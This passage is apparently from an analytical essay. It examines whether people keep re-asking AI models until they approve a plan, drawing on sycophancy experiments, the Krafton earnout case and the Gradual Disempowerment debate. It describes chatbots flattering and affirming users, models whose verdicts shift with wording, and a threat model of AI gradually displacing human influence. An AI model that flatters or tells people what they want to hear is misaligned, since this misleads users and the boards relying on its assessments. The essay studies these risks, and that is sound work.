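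Each participant used only one assistant, so the ratings don't show which one people would pick if they could try several. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 Americans that choice. Participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, labeled only A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. When asked which version they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 percent of participants picked the affirming one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

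Those who picked the agreeable version were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The participants seem to have known that an agreeable conversation is different from good advice, and most of them chose the agreeable conversation. But they were asked which version they wanted to keep talking to. A principal deciding on a reorganization might answer differently if asked whose advice she wanted.

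The neutral version was also plainer than an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had a second AI remove any validating language from its replies. The experiment therefore shows that most people prefer an affirming AI to one without any affirmation, but not that they want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

An advisor can also agree with a person's reasons while rejecting her decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 121 people in the US and UK. They first used a questionnaire to measure each participant's values, then showed everyone eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. If a participant valued caring for others more than achievement, the replies were as follows:

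| Advice | Reason given | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Showing up is good for your reputation | 29% |
| Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most often wanted advice from the advisor that shared their values and recommended the opposite decision. This is weak evidence against confirmatory advice-seeking. The other two advisors always recommended the decision that the participant's values favored, and together they received 60 percent of the choices, close to the 67 percent expected if people had picked at random. The advisor they chose most often may also have gained from being the only one with a different recommendation.

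A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to work out which decision fit each person's values, rather than using participants' own opinions about the dilemmas. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends may still think she should stay home and work. The study would then have counted the advisor that agreed with her as the one that disagreed.

The preference for this advisor also disappeared when participants considered the same three advisors for new tasks without seeing their recommendations, and none of the three was clearly ahead. Participants could also refuse all three, and did so in 12 percent of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act for them. So people may welcome an opposing view when they can ignore it, but may be more careful when the advisor's decision would take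 effect.

### Why people ask again

In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, followed ten people in their twenties who regularly used at least two AI services. For four days, participants wrote a diary entry each time they used one, recording which model they had chosen and why. The researchers collected 129 entries and then interviewed all ten participants.

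Four of the ten switched models to check facts. One, a designer, pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini and asked for supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct. Another showed ChatGPT Claude's answer to start a debate between them. These users were looking for disagreement, since a second model that repeats the first can't expose an error. Others switched because one model seemed better at ideas and another at polishing the text, or because they didn't want to wait for a slow model to make a trivial change.

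Three participants sometimes stayed with one model and reworked the prompt until the output met their needs. Their explanations suggest that they weren't shopping for agreement. One said that he added test cases until the model passed them, and an answer can fail a test case even if the user likes it. Another blamed bad results on lazy prompting. Still, the benefits director, who rewrote her question to open with the backlog, could also honestly say that she reworked it "until it met my needs." Pyo and colleagues didn't classify the entries by whether the user hoped for a particular verdict.

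One participant, a wildlife photographer, came closer to choosing a like-minded advisor. He preferred Gemini for identifying birds because it checked the beak and feathers in the order he would have. He was favoring a model that reasons as he does, much as struggling chief executives prefer advisors with their own background. This may also be a sensible way to judge a model on a subject he knows well.

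A sample of ten young, experienced users can't show what people usually do. Records of real conversations cover far more people, but they seldom show why users typed what they did. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyzes 250,000 conversations, uses an existing scheme that sorts users' responses to a problem into correcting the misunderstanding, repeating or restating the request, and starting over. The director's second and third attempts would count as restating the request, as would further attempts by someone whose first answer was in the wrong language.

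*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), a study of an AI design assistant, found that 44.4 percent of chat users reformulated their requests, compared with 33.1 percent of people searching a gallery. Most of the chat users were asking for changes to an image, such as a bluer color or a bolder font, so the higher rate is not evidence that chatbots encourage people to keep asking until they are satisfied. The study concludes that the overall figure mixes failed searches with ordinary revisions and does not measure either one.

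Some users repeat a request without giving a reason. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies these as "re-attempts without feedback". In one example, a user who had asked for ideas for prompts to make a phone wallpaper repeated the request with the word "best" added. In another, someone planning a summer camp asked for 20 more themes. Both users wanted better or additional ideas, and neither had asked a yes-or-no question.

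Students' messages to ChatGPT in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) provide a clearer case. One student told the chatbot that it was wrong and added, "when I ask the question again say the correct answer and why." Another told it that the answer was A and that the same question was coming again. These students knew which answer they wanted before they asked again. They may also have been right, since questions like these usually have a correct answer that a student could have found elsewhere. The study classifies such messages as frustration, and they were among the strongest signs that a student would stop using the chatbot. Frustrated users may therefore be more likely to leave than to keep asking.

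None of these studies separates a search for agreement from a search for quality. Company records might, if someone compared how often users regenerate after a yes and after a no, using only yes-or-no questions. Even a small difference would matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model says yes half of the time, and that users regenerate once after 30 percent of noes but only 5 percent of yeses. If the new answer is again equally likely to be a yes or a no, about 56 percent of users will end up with a yes, though none of them may think they are looking for one.

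That comparison would still leave some doubt about motive, because a model's refusals may be vaguer or less useful than its approvals. An experimenter could remove that doubt by writing equally good approvals and refusals and randomly choosing which one each user sees first. Model switching is harder to study because each company's records cover only its own chatbot. If the director gets three refusals from one company's chatbot and an approval from another's, the director will appear to have given up on the first and to have been satisfied at once by the second.

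In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 participants discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The effect is small, and the researchers measured a feeling, not whether anyone actually canceled a conversation. But it suggests that an agreeable first answer can end the search for advice. The user then has no need to ask again, so a record of the conversation would contain only one question and one answer, with no sign of a problem.

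### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

In the most thorough test of how agreement affects decisions, an agreeable chatbot made people less inclined to follow their first impulse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each person ten of thirty tasks. These included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy, and most tasks paid real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double but had a 10 percent chance of getting lost.

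Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending little or a substantial amount. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided immediately. In the others, they first talked for two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, telling it their leaning in their opening message. Half of these conversations were with an ordinary chatbot, and half were with one that had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

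The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. It also tended to agree with and flatter participants in all thirty tasks.

To measure the effect on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had leaned in opposite directions:

polarization = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

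where "up" means toward the higher number, such as sending more money. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favor, a conversation should widen this gap. The table shows how the two chatbots changed choices compared with no conversation, in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning | 62% | 77% |
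| Change among those leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among those leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot moved the two groups' choices closer together, shrinking the gap by about a fifth from the 1.03 standard deviations seen without a conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot left choices about where they would have been without any conversation. Sycophancy evidently weakened the useful effect, but even a chatbot instructed to build up people's confidence didn't make their choices more extreme on average.

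Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 percent thought a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring people closer together and that its sycophancy, by itself, would push them apart.

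The likely explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. More than a third of its arguments went against the participant's leaning, and someone who leans one way has probably thought less about the arguments for the other. Conversations can also narrow the gap by making people answer more randomly, and there were signs of this in the three tasks with only two options. When the researchers used participants' confidence instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But random answers would not have made people more accurate, and in tasks with a correct answer, participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

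Participants didn't want more sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. All three differences are tiny, and the last was only marginally significant. These results may be consistent with the finding that most people chose a sycophantic AI over a neutral one, because Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot that was already about as agreeable as other current models. They suggest that companies may have found roughly the level of sycophancy that users like.

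These results are reassuring about people who ask once and listen to the answer, but we can learn little from them about shopping for agreement, because participants had no way to do it. They were assigned one chatbot for each task and couldn't regenerate an answer or consult a second model. After each conversation, they could say whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, but the researchers acted on this for only 1 percent of participants. Participants also had to stay in the conversation for at least two and a half minutes and could earn a bonus for being engaged and keeping to the topic, whereas the director could close the window as soon as she saw the word "no".

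The difference matters because the benefit came from arguments that participants hadn't asked for, and people who re-ask until the AI agrees discard those arguments. Across tasks and both chatbots, the gap narrowed by about 0.011 standard deviations less for each additional percentage point of supporting arguments. By a rough extrapolation, the benefit would disappear once about 80 percent of the arguments were supportive. Someone who regenerates until a reply is almost entirely favorable could pass that point, and might then be pushed further in the direction she already leaned. Nobody has tested this, but a version of the experiment that let some participants regenerate replies or switch models would test it directly.

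Participants had also said only which way they were leaning, while Chaxel and colleagues found one-sided searching only after people had chosen. A principal who has announced her plan may be less attentive to an objection than someone deciding how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves a person's identity or ego.

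### Advice that leaves the decision alone

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI advisor with a human one. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it.

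The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47 percent. Participants noticed that the AI was more inclined to reassure them, but they rated it much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Among both human and AI advisors, those who seemed more sycophantic also seemed less manipulative.

None of this had a clear effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given its margins of error, AI advice could have done anything from lowering average donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

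An advisor who approves of whatever people already intend will mostly leave their intentions unchanged. The lack of a difference is therefore expected with a sycophantic advisor and doesn't show that the sycophancy was harmless. A friendly advisor is valuable because he sometimes withholds approval, but the AI never openly challenged a participant's plan, and human advisors did so in only 3 percent of conversations. If some participants were about to make a choice they would regret, neither kind of advisor was likely to stop them.

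The AI's recommendations also depended heavily on the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. A principal who discusses her plan with a chatbot may get an answer that reflects her own wishes, even if the same model would recommend something quite different if it didn't know them.

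Longer use may matter more than one conversation. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 participants, people who regularly discussed personal topics with a sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those assigned a neutral or challenging one. By the end, the sycophantic AI's users were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Both findings are based on what participants said they would do, and the researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, so that approval could do harm.

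All of these experiments measure how agreement affects the person who asks. The director had settled on her plan before she opened the chatbot. Even if its approval didn't change her mind, it could still persuade her board.

### The Krafton earnout

Commentators have cited a dispute involving Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, as an example of an executive looking for an AI that would agree with him. Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in charge of operations. Krafton could take over only if it dismissed all three for serious misconduct or they broke certain conditions.

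Vice Chancellor Will (2026) reconstructed the events behind *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* from messages and testimony after a trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team predicted that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an earnout of about $192 million if it came out in August as planned. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared that paying would make him look like a pushover. He began to consider dismissing the studio's leaders.

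His own head of corporate development, Maria Park, advised against it. She first told him that the game wasn't in such bad shape, which could become a point of dispute in court. On June 2, she warned him that even if Krafton dismissed the leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the money if the studio met its sales goal, and it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, and its answer, that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, supported Park's warning. Kim told Park about the answer, complained that under this contract Krafton could only be "dragged around", and asked her to contact the legal department.

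On ChatGPT's suggestion, he had set up a task force, "Project X", to either negotiate a deal over the earnout or take control of the studio. In his next known request, he asked the chatbot a different question: how to proceed if there was no deal. It produced a strategy that included locking the studio out of the platform where it sold its games, presenting the conflict to fans as a matter of quality, and preparing material for a legal defense. Krafton followed most of it over the next month and dismissed the three leaders on July 1. Will ruled that this broke the contract, restored Gill to his position and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. She left damages for a later stage.

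In *AI as executive advisor*, a commentary for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland writes that Kim bypassed his legal team, disliked Park's answer and found an AI that gave him the answer he wanted. This description doesn't fit the court's account well. Kim had involved the legal department by the end of May, and it later drafted a letter of demands to the founders. More importantly, he didn't want the AI's first answer either.

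Kim heard from Park and then from ChatGPT that the earnout would be hard to avoid. He disregarded both answers, as someone shopping for agreement would, but apparently without first getting an answer he wanted. In Will's account of the following weeks, ChatGPT doesn't take back its answer or tell him that a takeover would be lawful. On the surviving evidence, then, this was not shopping for agreement as defined here.

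His second request does look like confirmatory advice-seeking. He treated the aim as settled and asked only how to achieve it, not whether he should, so the reply was likely to support what he already wanted. ChatGPT did include some cautions, such as outside consultation and leaving room for a compromise.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about canceling the earnout, so we can't know how often he asked. He wrote to Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn ..." This could mean that earlier answers had been more hopeful, or it could just be loose wording. If they had been more hopeful, he kept asking after he got them, which someone looking for an answer that agreed with him wouldn't do.

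It is also unclear how much the chatbot changed Kim's decisions. He was thinking about dismissals before he consulted it, and he also had human help. Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, circulated a plan of his own on June 4 after talking to Kim. On June 27, with negotiations stalled, Yoon suggested that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." The goal was Kim's own, and ChatGPT seems to have contributed the task force and many of the steps.

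Tests that count how often a model changes its verdict would not detect what Kim did, because he never needed the verdict to change. Someone who gets a no to "Should we do this?" can ask "How should we do this?" and get several pages of detailed help on the first try. Other people may then take the plan as a sign that the AI approved of it.

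## Seeking approval for a plan to hand decisions to AI

The benefits director's proposal is a *delegation plan* because it would hand a class of decisions from people to an AI system. By itself it would change one office, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such handovers could together leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

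The argument starts with why large institutions serve people's interests. Companies need people to do the work, and governments need the taxes people pay on their wages, so both have practical reasons to keep people fairly content. As AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken. Voting and consumer choice may also become less effective, and organizations that insist on keeping people in charge may lose out to faster competitors. *Gradual disempowerment* is the resulting loss of human influence, although each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

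### The hope that honest advisors will warn people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in the comments on the paper's post on the forum LessWrong. He assumed that developers learn to *align* AI systems, so that each system reliably does what the person it serves wants. People could then, he argued, ask their AI where a new way of running a company or a government would lead, and choose something else if it would leave everyone powerless. Shareholders, board members and governments would want to know this for selfish reasons. Greenblatt accepted that some people might deceive others to gain power, but he didn't believe that very powerful people would wait to seek any advice until the organizations they run had already misled them.

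*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, applies the same idea to the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, truthful assistants could warn them that they were heading for catastrophe, and the critic finds it hard to see why they would then carry on. The critic adds that a gradual process leaves time to respond to problems as they appear.

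Duvenaud, a co-author, agreed that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address. He replied that even fully aligned assistants may not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He gave the example of neighboring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to commit themselves to positions they can't back down from, while the states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power under it. Duvenaud isn't certain which would happen, but thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

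A later post by one of the paper's authors, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes that everyone has a personal AI representative. Companies and states would have them too, and could pay for more capable ones. A person can sometimes outsmart a company today because it still relies on human thinking, but someone with a cheap model would probably lose to a company using the best one available. A company's AIs could also share information and work toward a single goal, while individuals' AIs would serve people who want different things. The post concludes that personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

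In a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit also argued that the nominal head of a state or large company often serves the institution more than he controls it, and that the institution's AI would serve the institution too. He gave the example of the British king, who has little say over many of the things officials do in his name. Another commenter replied that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of rebellion, which is very different from losing power without noticing.

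Most of these answers accept that people would ask for advice and listen to it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion questioned this, pointing out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but either didn't ask or didn't listen. Good advice can also fail when the principal asks, as Greenblatt expects, and gets an honest warning, but keeps asking in search of agreement.

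### The shopping objection

The objection has four premises:

1. The principal already favors the delegation plan.
2. Some available model or wording will approve it.
3. The principal can ignore or hide the refusals.
4. The approval changes what the principal or other people do.

If all four are true, advisors can be honest on average and their warnings can still go unheeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organizations each consider a handover that would harm them, and that AI advisors refuse such plans 90 percent of the time. If each organization asked once, 100 plans would be approved. Now suppose that 300 of the organizations are willing to ask until they get a yes, up to ten times, and that the advisors' answers are independent. Each of the 300 would have about a 65 percent chance of approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so about 195 of their plans would be approved, along with 70 from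 the 700 organizations that ask once. That makes 265 harmful plans approved, although about nine in ten of the answers were still refusals. The true increase would be smaller, because answers from AI models are seldom independent.

The objection holds even if nearly all models are truthful, because someone shopping around for approval could still succeed if one of them sometimes says yes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a more extreme possibility, in which people and governments come to prefer AIs that flatter them and companies stop offering truthful ones. It finds this story coherent but doubts that the risk is large, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

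There appears to be no published study in which people, or researchers acting for them, repeatedly asked AI models about plans to hand decisions to AI and then acted on the answers, though one may exist. The evidence for each premise therefore comes from studies of other questions, and applying it to these plans is an inference.

### Who wants to hand decisions over

Many people don't want an AI to decide for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a well-chosen trade could benefit both sides, but nobody knew the others' values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI, and could skip the help on any turn. Afterwards they said which kind they would want for another game.

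| Kind of help | What the AI did | Participants who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggested a move that the participant could change | 107 | +0.006 |
| Coach | Commented on a move that the participant had drafted | 37 | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto | 47 | +0.084 |
| None | | 52 | |

The last column shows gains over groups without AI, which averaged 0.537, as a share of the largest possible gain. The delegate produced the best results, but the evidence is only suggestive. Its advantage over no AI was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, although Zhu and colleagues matched its recruitment and pay.

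People who preferred the advisor often mentioned control. One liked getting help when the game became complicated but keeping "full control". Even in the games with a delegate, about 35 percent of participants never let it make an offer for them. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues were also warier of an AI that would act for them.

I think this reluctance protects less against delegation plans than it appears to. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants that the AI traded better than people, but the director has probably heard a lot about her system's accuracy. More importantly, the participants were giving up their own moves, while the director would be giving up her caseworkers' decisions and keeping her own job and authority. People may be quite willing to hand over someone else's control even if they guard their own carefully.

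The same limit applies to Greenblatt's point about self-interest. A minister has a strong reason to ask whether a reform will leave her powerless, but less reason to ask whether it will do the same to her officials or the public. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* partly accepts this, since it treats power concentrating in a few hands as much more likely than everyone losing power.

Some people also give up their own decisions readily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world AI use, describes a professional who asks over eight messages whether to send a project update, whether to send it on Wednesday or Thursday morning, and whether to send it at 11am or 3pm. The user explains that "my gut keeps telling me otherwise." We can't tell from one example how common this behavior is. The user also habitually asks about individual decisions rather than seeking approval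 for a plan to delegate them.

An official may also favor a handover because she expects angry appeals and would rather have a system make the rejections for her. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that delegating can shift accountability, but also that people are especially reluctant to delegate morally important decisions.

The objection can hold even if most people don't favor delegation. Only 47 of Zhu's 243 participants preferred the delegate, but a person who drafts a delegation plan probably belongs to a similar minority. She has often made up her mind before she asks an AI about the plan, and people tend to start searching one-sidedly once they have decided.

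### Finding a model or wording that approves

Every leading model would probably reject some delegation plans, however the principal described them. For less clear-cut plans, the closest evidence is about when AI agents should act without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent might, for example, send an email, edit a file or make a purchase. The models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Putting the question in a different but equivalent way changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. That was the largest change, and approving one purchase is very different from approving a system that will decide thousands of cases. But it shows that models' answers about how much an AI may do alone can depend heavily on the wording.

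Every model also stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. This is a problem for a director whose plan relies on the system to refer doubtful cases to staff. A model may describe sensible limits when she asks about the plan but follow them less often when doing the work. Explicit rules may be a fairly simple remedy, since the same models followed them almost perfectly.

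Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested something closer to the director's choice between caseworkers and software. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model's average rating was higher for the human expert, by between 5 and 31 points.

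They then changed the form of the question. For six tasks, such as predicting which students would do well or who would commit another crime, they showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One of the two was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. Since the human was the better predictor in half the trials, a good judge would have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it in about 70 percent of the trials on student performance and on repeat offending. In the trials on heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 53 percent of the time and on the cardiologist 35 percent, and expressed no preference in the rest.

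A principal using those models could have got a more favorable answer by pasting in performance records instead of asking whom to trust. The label also affected the models' answers, which showed more trust in an "expert algorithm" than in a plain "algorithm", and less in an "LLM agent".

The pattern changed when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5. The average difference in trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than before. They were also much better at betting on the more accurate predictor, though they still had a weak preference for algorithms. If anything, they now favored algorithms more when asked directly about trust than when betting. An honest comparison of track records may therefore have become harder to manipulate. A principal can't count on the wording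 that worked on last year's models, but she can try several wordings with almost no effort.

Models may also suggest AI before anyone proposes it. According to *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly rank AI first. If the director asked an open question about how to shorten the wait, a model might therefore recommend the plan she already has. That is again an inference, because a model that ranks AI highly among fields or products might not approve a system that rejects applicants without human review.

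Several features of plans to hand decisions to AI may make it easier than with other questions to keep asking until an advisor agrees, though nobody has measured this. One is that the evidence is often mixed enough for an honest advisor to argue either way. In the trading game, for example, accepted trades in the advisor games created more value when the AI had proposed them (3.20) than when participants had proposed them without help (2.68). Zhu and colleagues conclude that people reduce the AI's benefits by changing or ignoring its suggestions, which a model could fairly cite in favor of removing human review. But the AI's accepted trades were worth almost the same in the delegate games (3.29), and the larger difference between the two kinds of game was in the trades participants proposed without help, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games. A model could just as fairly cite this as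 a sign that human interference isn't the whole explanation.

Results can also arrive too late to settle the argument. The director's backlog might shrink within weeks, but the loss of staff who can recognize a wrongful rejection might go unnoticed for years.

The principal also decides what the question is about. She can ask whether the software makes fewer errors than her caseworkers, and never mention what happens to the people it wrongly rejects. Or she can divide the plan into steps, first asking whether AI may sort the applications, then whether it may approve the obvious ones, then whether it may draft rejections for a caseworker to sign, and finally whether the signature is still worth the delay. A sensible advisor could approve each step even if they would reject the whole plan. This is confirmatory advice-seeking rather than shopping, because she doesn't need to discard any refusals.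 It fits gradual disempowerment especially well, since that also happens through many small handovers.

### What happens to the refusals

A principal can easily ignore a refusal, but may find it harder to hide from other people. Greenblatt's argument is stronger here than it first seems, because it doesn't depend on the principal being honest. Board members, auditors or opposition politicians can put the plan to a model themselves for a few cents, and if the model usually refuses, most of them will find out.

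Asking an AI independently about the plan is a useful check only if someone thinks to do it and knows enough about the plan. A board member who pastes in the director's memo gives the AI the director's description of the problem, without whatever the director chose to leave out. Boards and ministers often see only a short paper with a recommendation. If the paper mentions a favorable AI assessment, its writer has no particular reason to say how many other assessments there were. A careful reader would therefore give the approval less weight, but it is unknown how many readers do.

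Opponents of a plan can do the same. The caseworkers' union could keep asking a model until it gets an answer against the proposal, then present that answer to the board as an independent assessment. With ten independent tries on the neutral advisor from the earlier calculations, a supporter would get at least one yes for 97 percent of bad plans, and an opponent would get at least one no for 97 percent of good plans, so a board that received one answer from each side would learn almost nothing from either.

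It isn't clear who gains if both sides shop for AI advice that supports them. The director chooses when to raise the plan and how to describe it, and the union may hear of it only after the board has voted. But opponents may only need to create enough doubt for the board to postpone a decision. Shopping could therefore block good handovers as well as help bad ones get approved. If the union used a chatbot's cautious answer to delay a good plan, applicants would keep waiting eleven weeks.

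### Private reassurance and public approval

An approval can reassure the person who asked for it or persuade someone else, but there is only weak evidence that it changes the asker's own decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic chatbots didn't push people's choices further apart. Maier and colleagues found no clear effect of AI advice on donations, even though the AI shared more facts than human advisors and justified its recommendations more often.

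A principal who has the authority to automate the office and is determined to use it may not need reassurance. She will probably go ahead whatever the models answer, much as Krafton's chief executive did. In that case, shopping for approval results from her determination and doesn't cause the handover. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, but it doesn't support the hopeful reply, because a warning wouldn't stop her either.

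Advice might have a larger effect over a long relationship than in a single conversation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose behavior comes partly from their own habits and partly from an AI's advice:

what the person does next = (1 − ε) × what they would do by themselves + ε × what the advice directs

Here ε is the share of behavior that currently follows the advice, and the two parts of the mixture are probabilities of what happens next. In the model, following advice today raises ε tomorrow, so the AI's influence can grow even though the person remains free to ignore every message. This is a mathematical argument, with no measurements of how fast ε rises in real users.

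*gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point from personal experience. It gives odds of around 80 percent that successful delegation encourages more delegation and that good advice drives this loop instead of guarding against it. If so, the hopeful reply has a problem even without shopping, because honest and useful advisors would also lead people to hand over more. A shopper's case is somewhat different because she follows only the answers she wanted, so at first she influences the advice more than it influences her. But a plan that turns out well could still make her more willing to propose the next one.

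Approval may matter more when the principal needs other people's consent. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied how far people adopt moral judgments from AI or from other people. Participants shown an AI's judgments with its reasons did not conform significantly more or less than participants shown human judgments. The study concludes that an AI's reasons can sway moral judgments because they make the AI look unbiased and purely rational. The director's board might see an AI's favorable assessment that way too, especially if it came with several paragraphs of careful argument.

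Unlike those participants, board members know the director, may have their own experts, and share responsibility for the outcome. There seems to be no experiment in which a board or a minister receives an AI approval that someone selected from several answers. That step of the objection therefore rests on inference, although it is probably where shopping for approval could do the most damage, because the board can't weigh refusals it has never seen.

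An approval may also be useful if the plan goes wrong. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants imagined being a new employee who had relied on either an AI or a human expert, and explained how they would justify that choice. They often shifted the blame, for instance by saying they had overestimated the AI's abilities or the expert's competence. This gives even a principal who has already decided a reason to keep asking until an advisor or AI approves, since she may want an approval on file before a newspaper reports the first wrongful rejection. Relying on the AI may not protect her well, though, because participants expressed regret more often when the employee had chosen it over the expert.

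### When the approval is correct

So far I have mostly treated refusals as warnings, but some will be mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might decide better and even give people more effective control over what happens to them. Refusing to hand decisions over could then be a grave mistake. In the benefits office, a system that was more accurate than the caseworkers and cleared the backlog would help people who now wait almost three months for money they need.

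Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on the paper's summary, which Kulveit (2025) had also posted to another forum. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. A related argument is that people could learn to care about AIs and so mind less about sharing the future with them. Duvenaud responded by asking whether the AIs would care about people in return.

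If four in five delegation plans are good, a board would be right more often by approving them all than by following the neutral advisor, who misjudges 30 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. Shopping for a yes then does no harm, because most of the plans the advisor refuses are good.

The calculation changes if mistaken approvals do more harm than mistaken refusals. Suppose that wrongly refusing a good plan costs 1 unit and wrongly approving a bad one costs c units. The average costs per plan are then

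approving everything: 0.2c

following the advisor: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 × c = 0.24 + 0.06c

Following the advisor is better when c exceeds 0.24 ÷ 0.14, or about 1.7. Whether a delegation plan passes that threshold depends largely on how easily the organization could reverse it. The board can reconsider a rejected plan next year, but it may struggle to restore human review after the experienced caseworkers have left. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be very hard to undo, while the critic expects a slow process to leave time for corrections. If the board decides that a bad handover would be harmful enough to justify following the advisor, it needs to see the advisor's rejections, which it won't if every director keeps asking until she gets a yes.

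## Ways to keep repeated consultation informative

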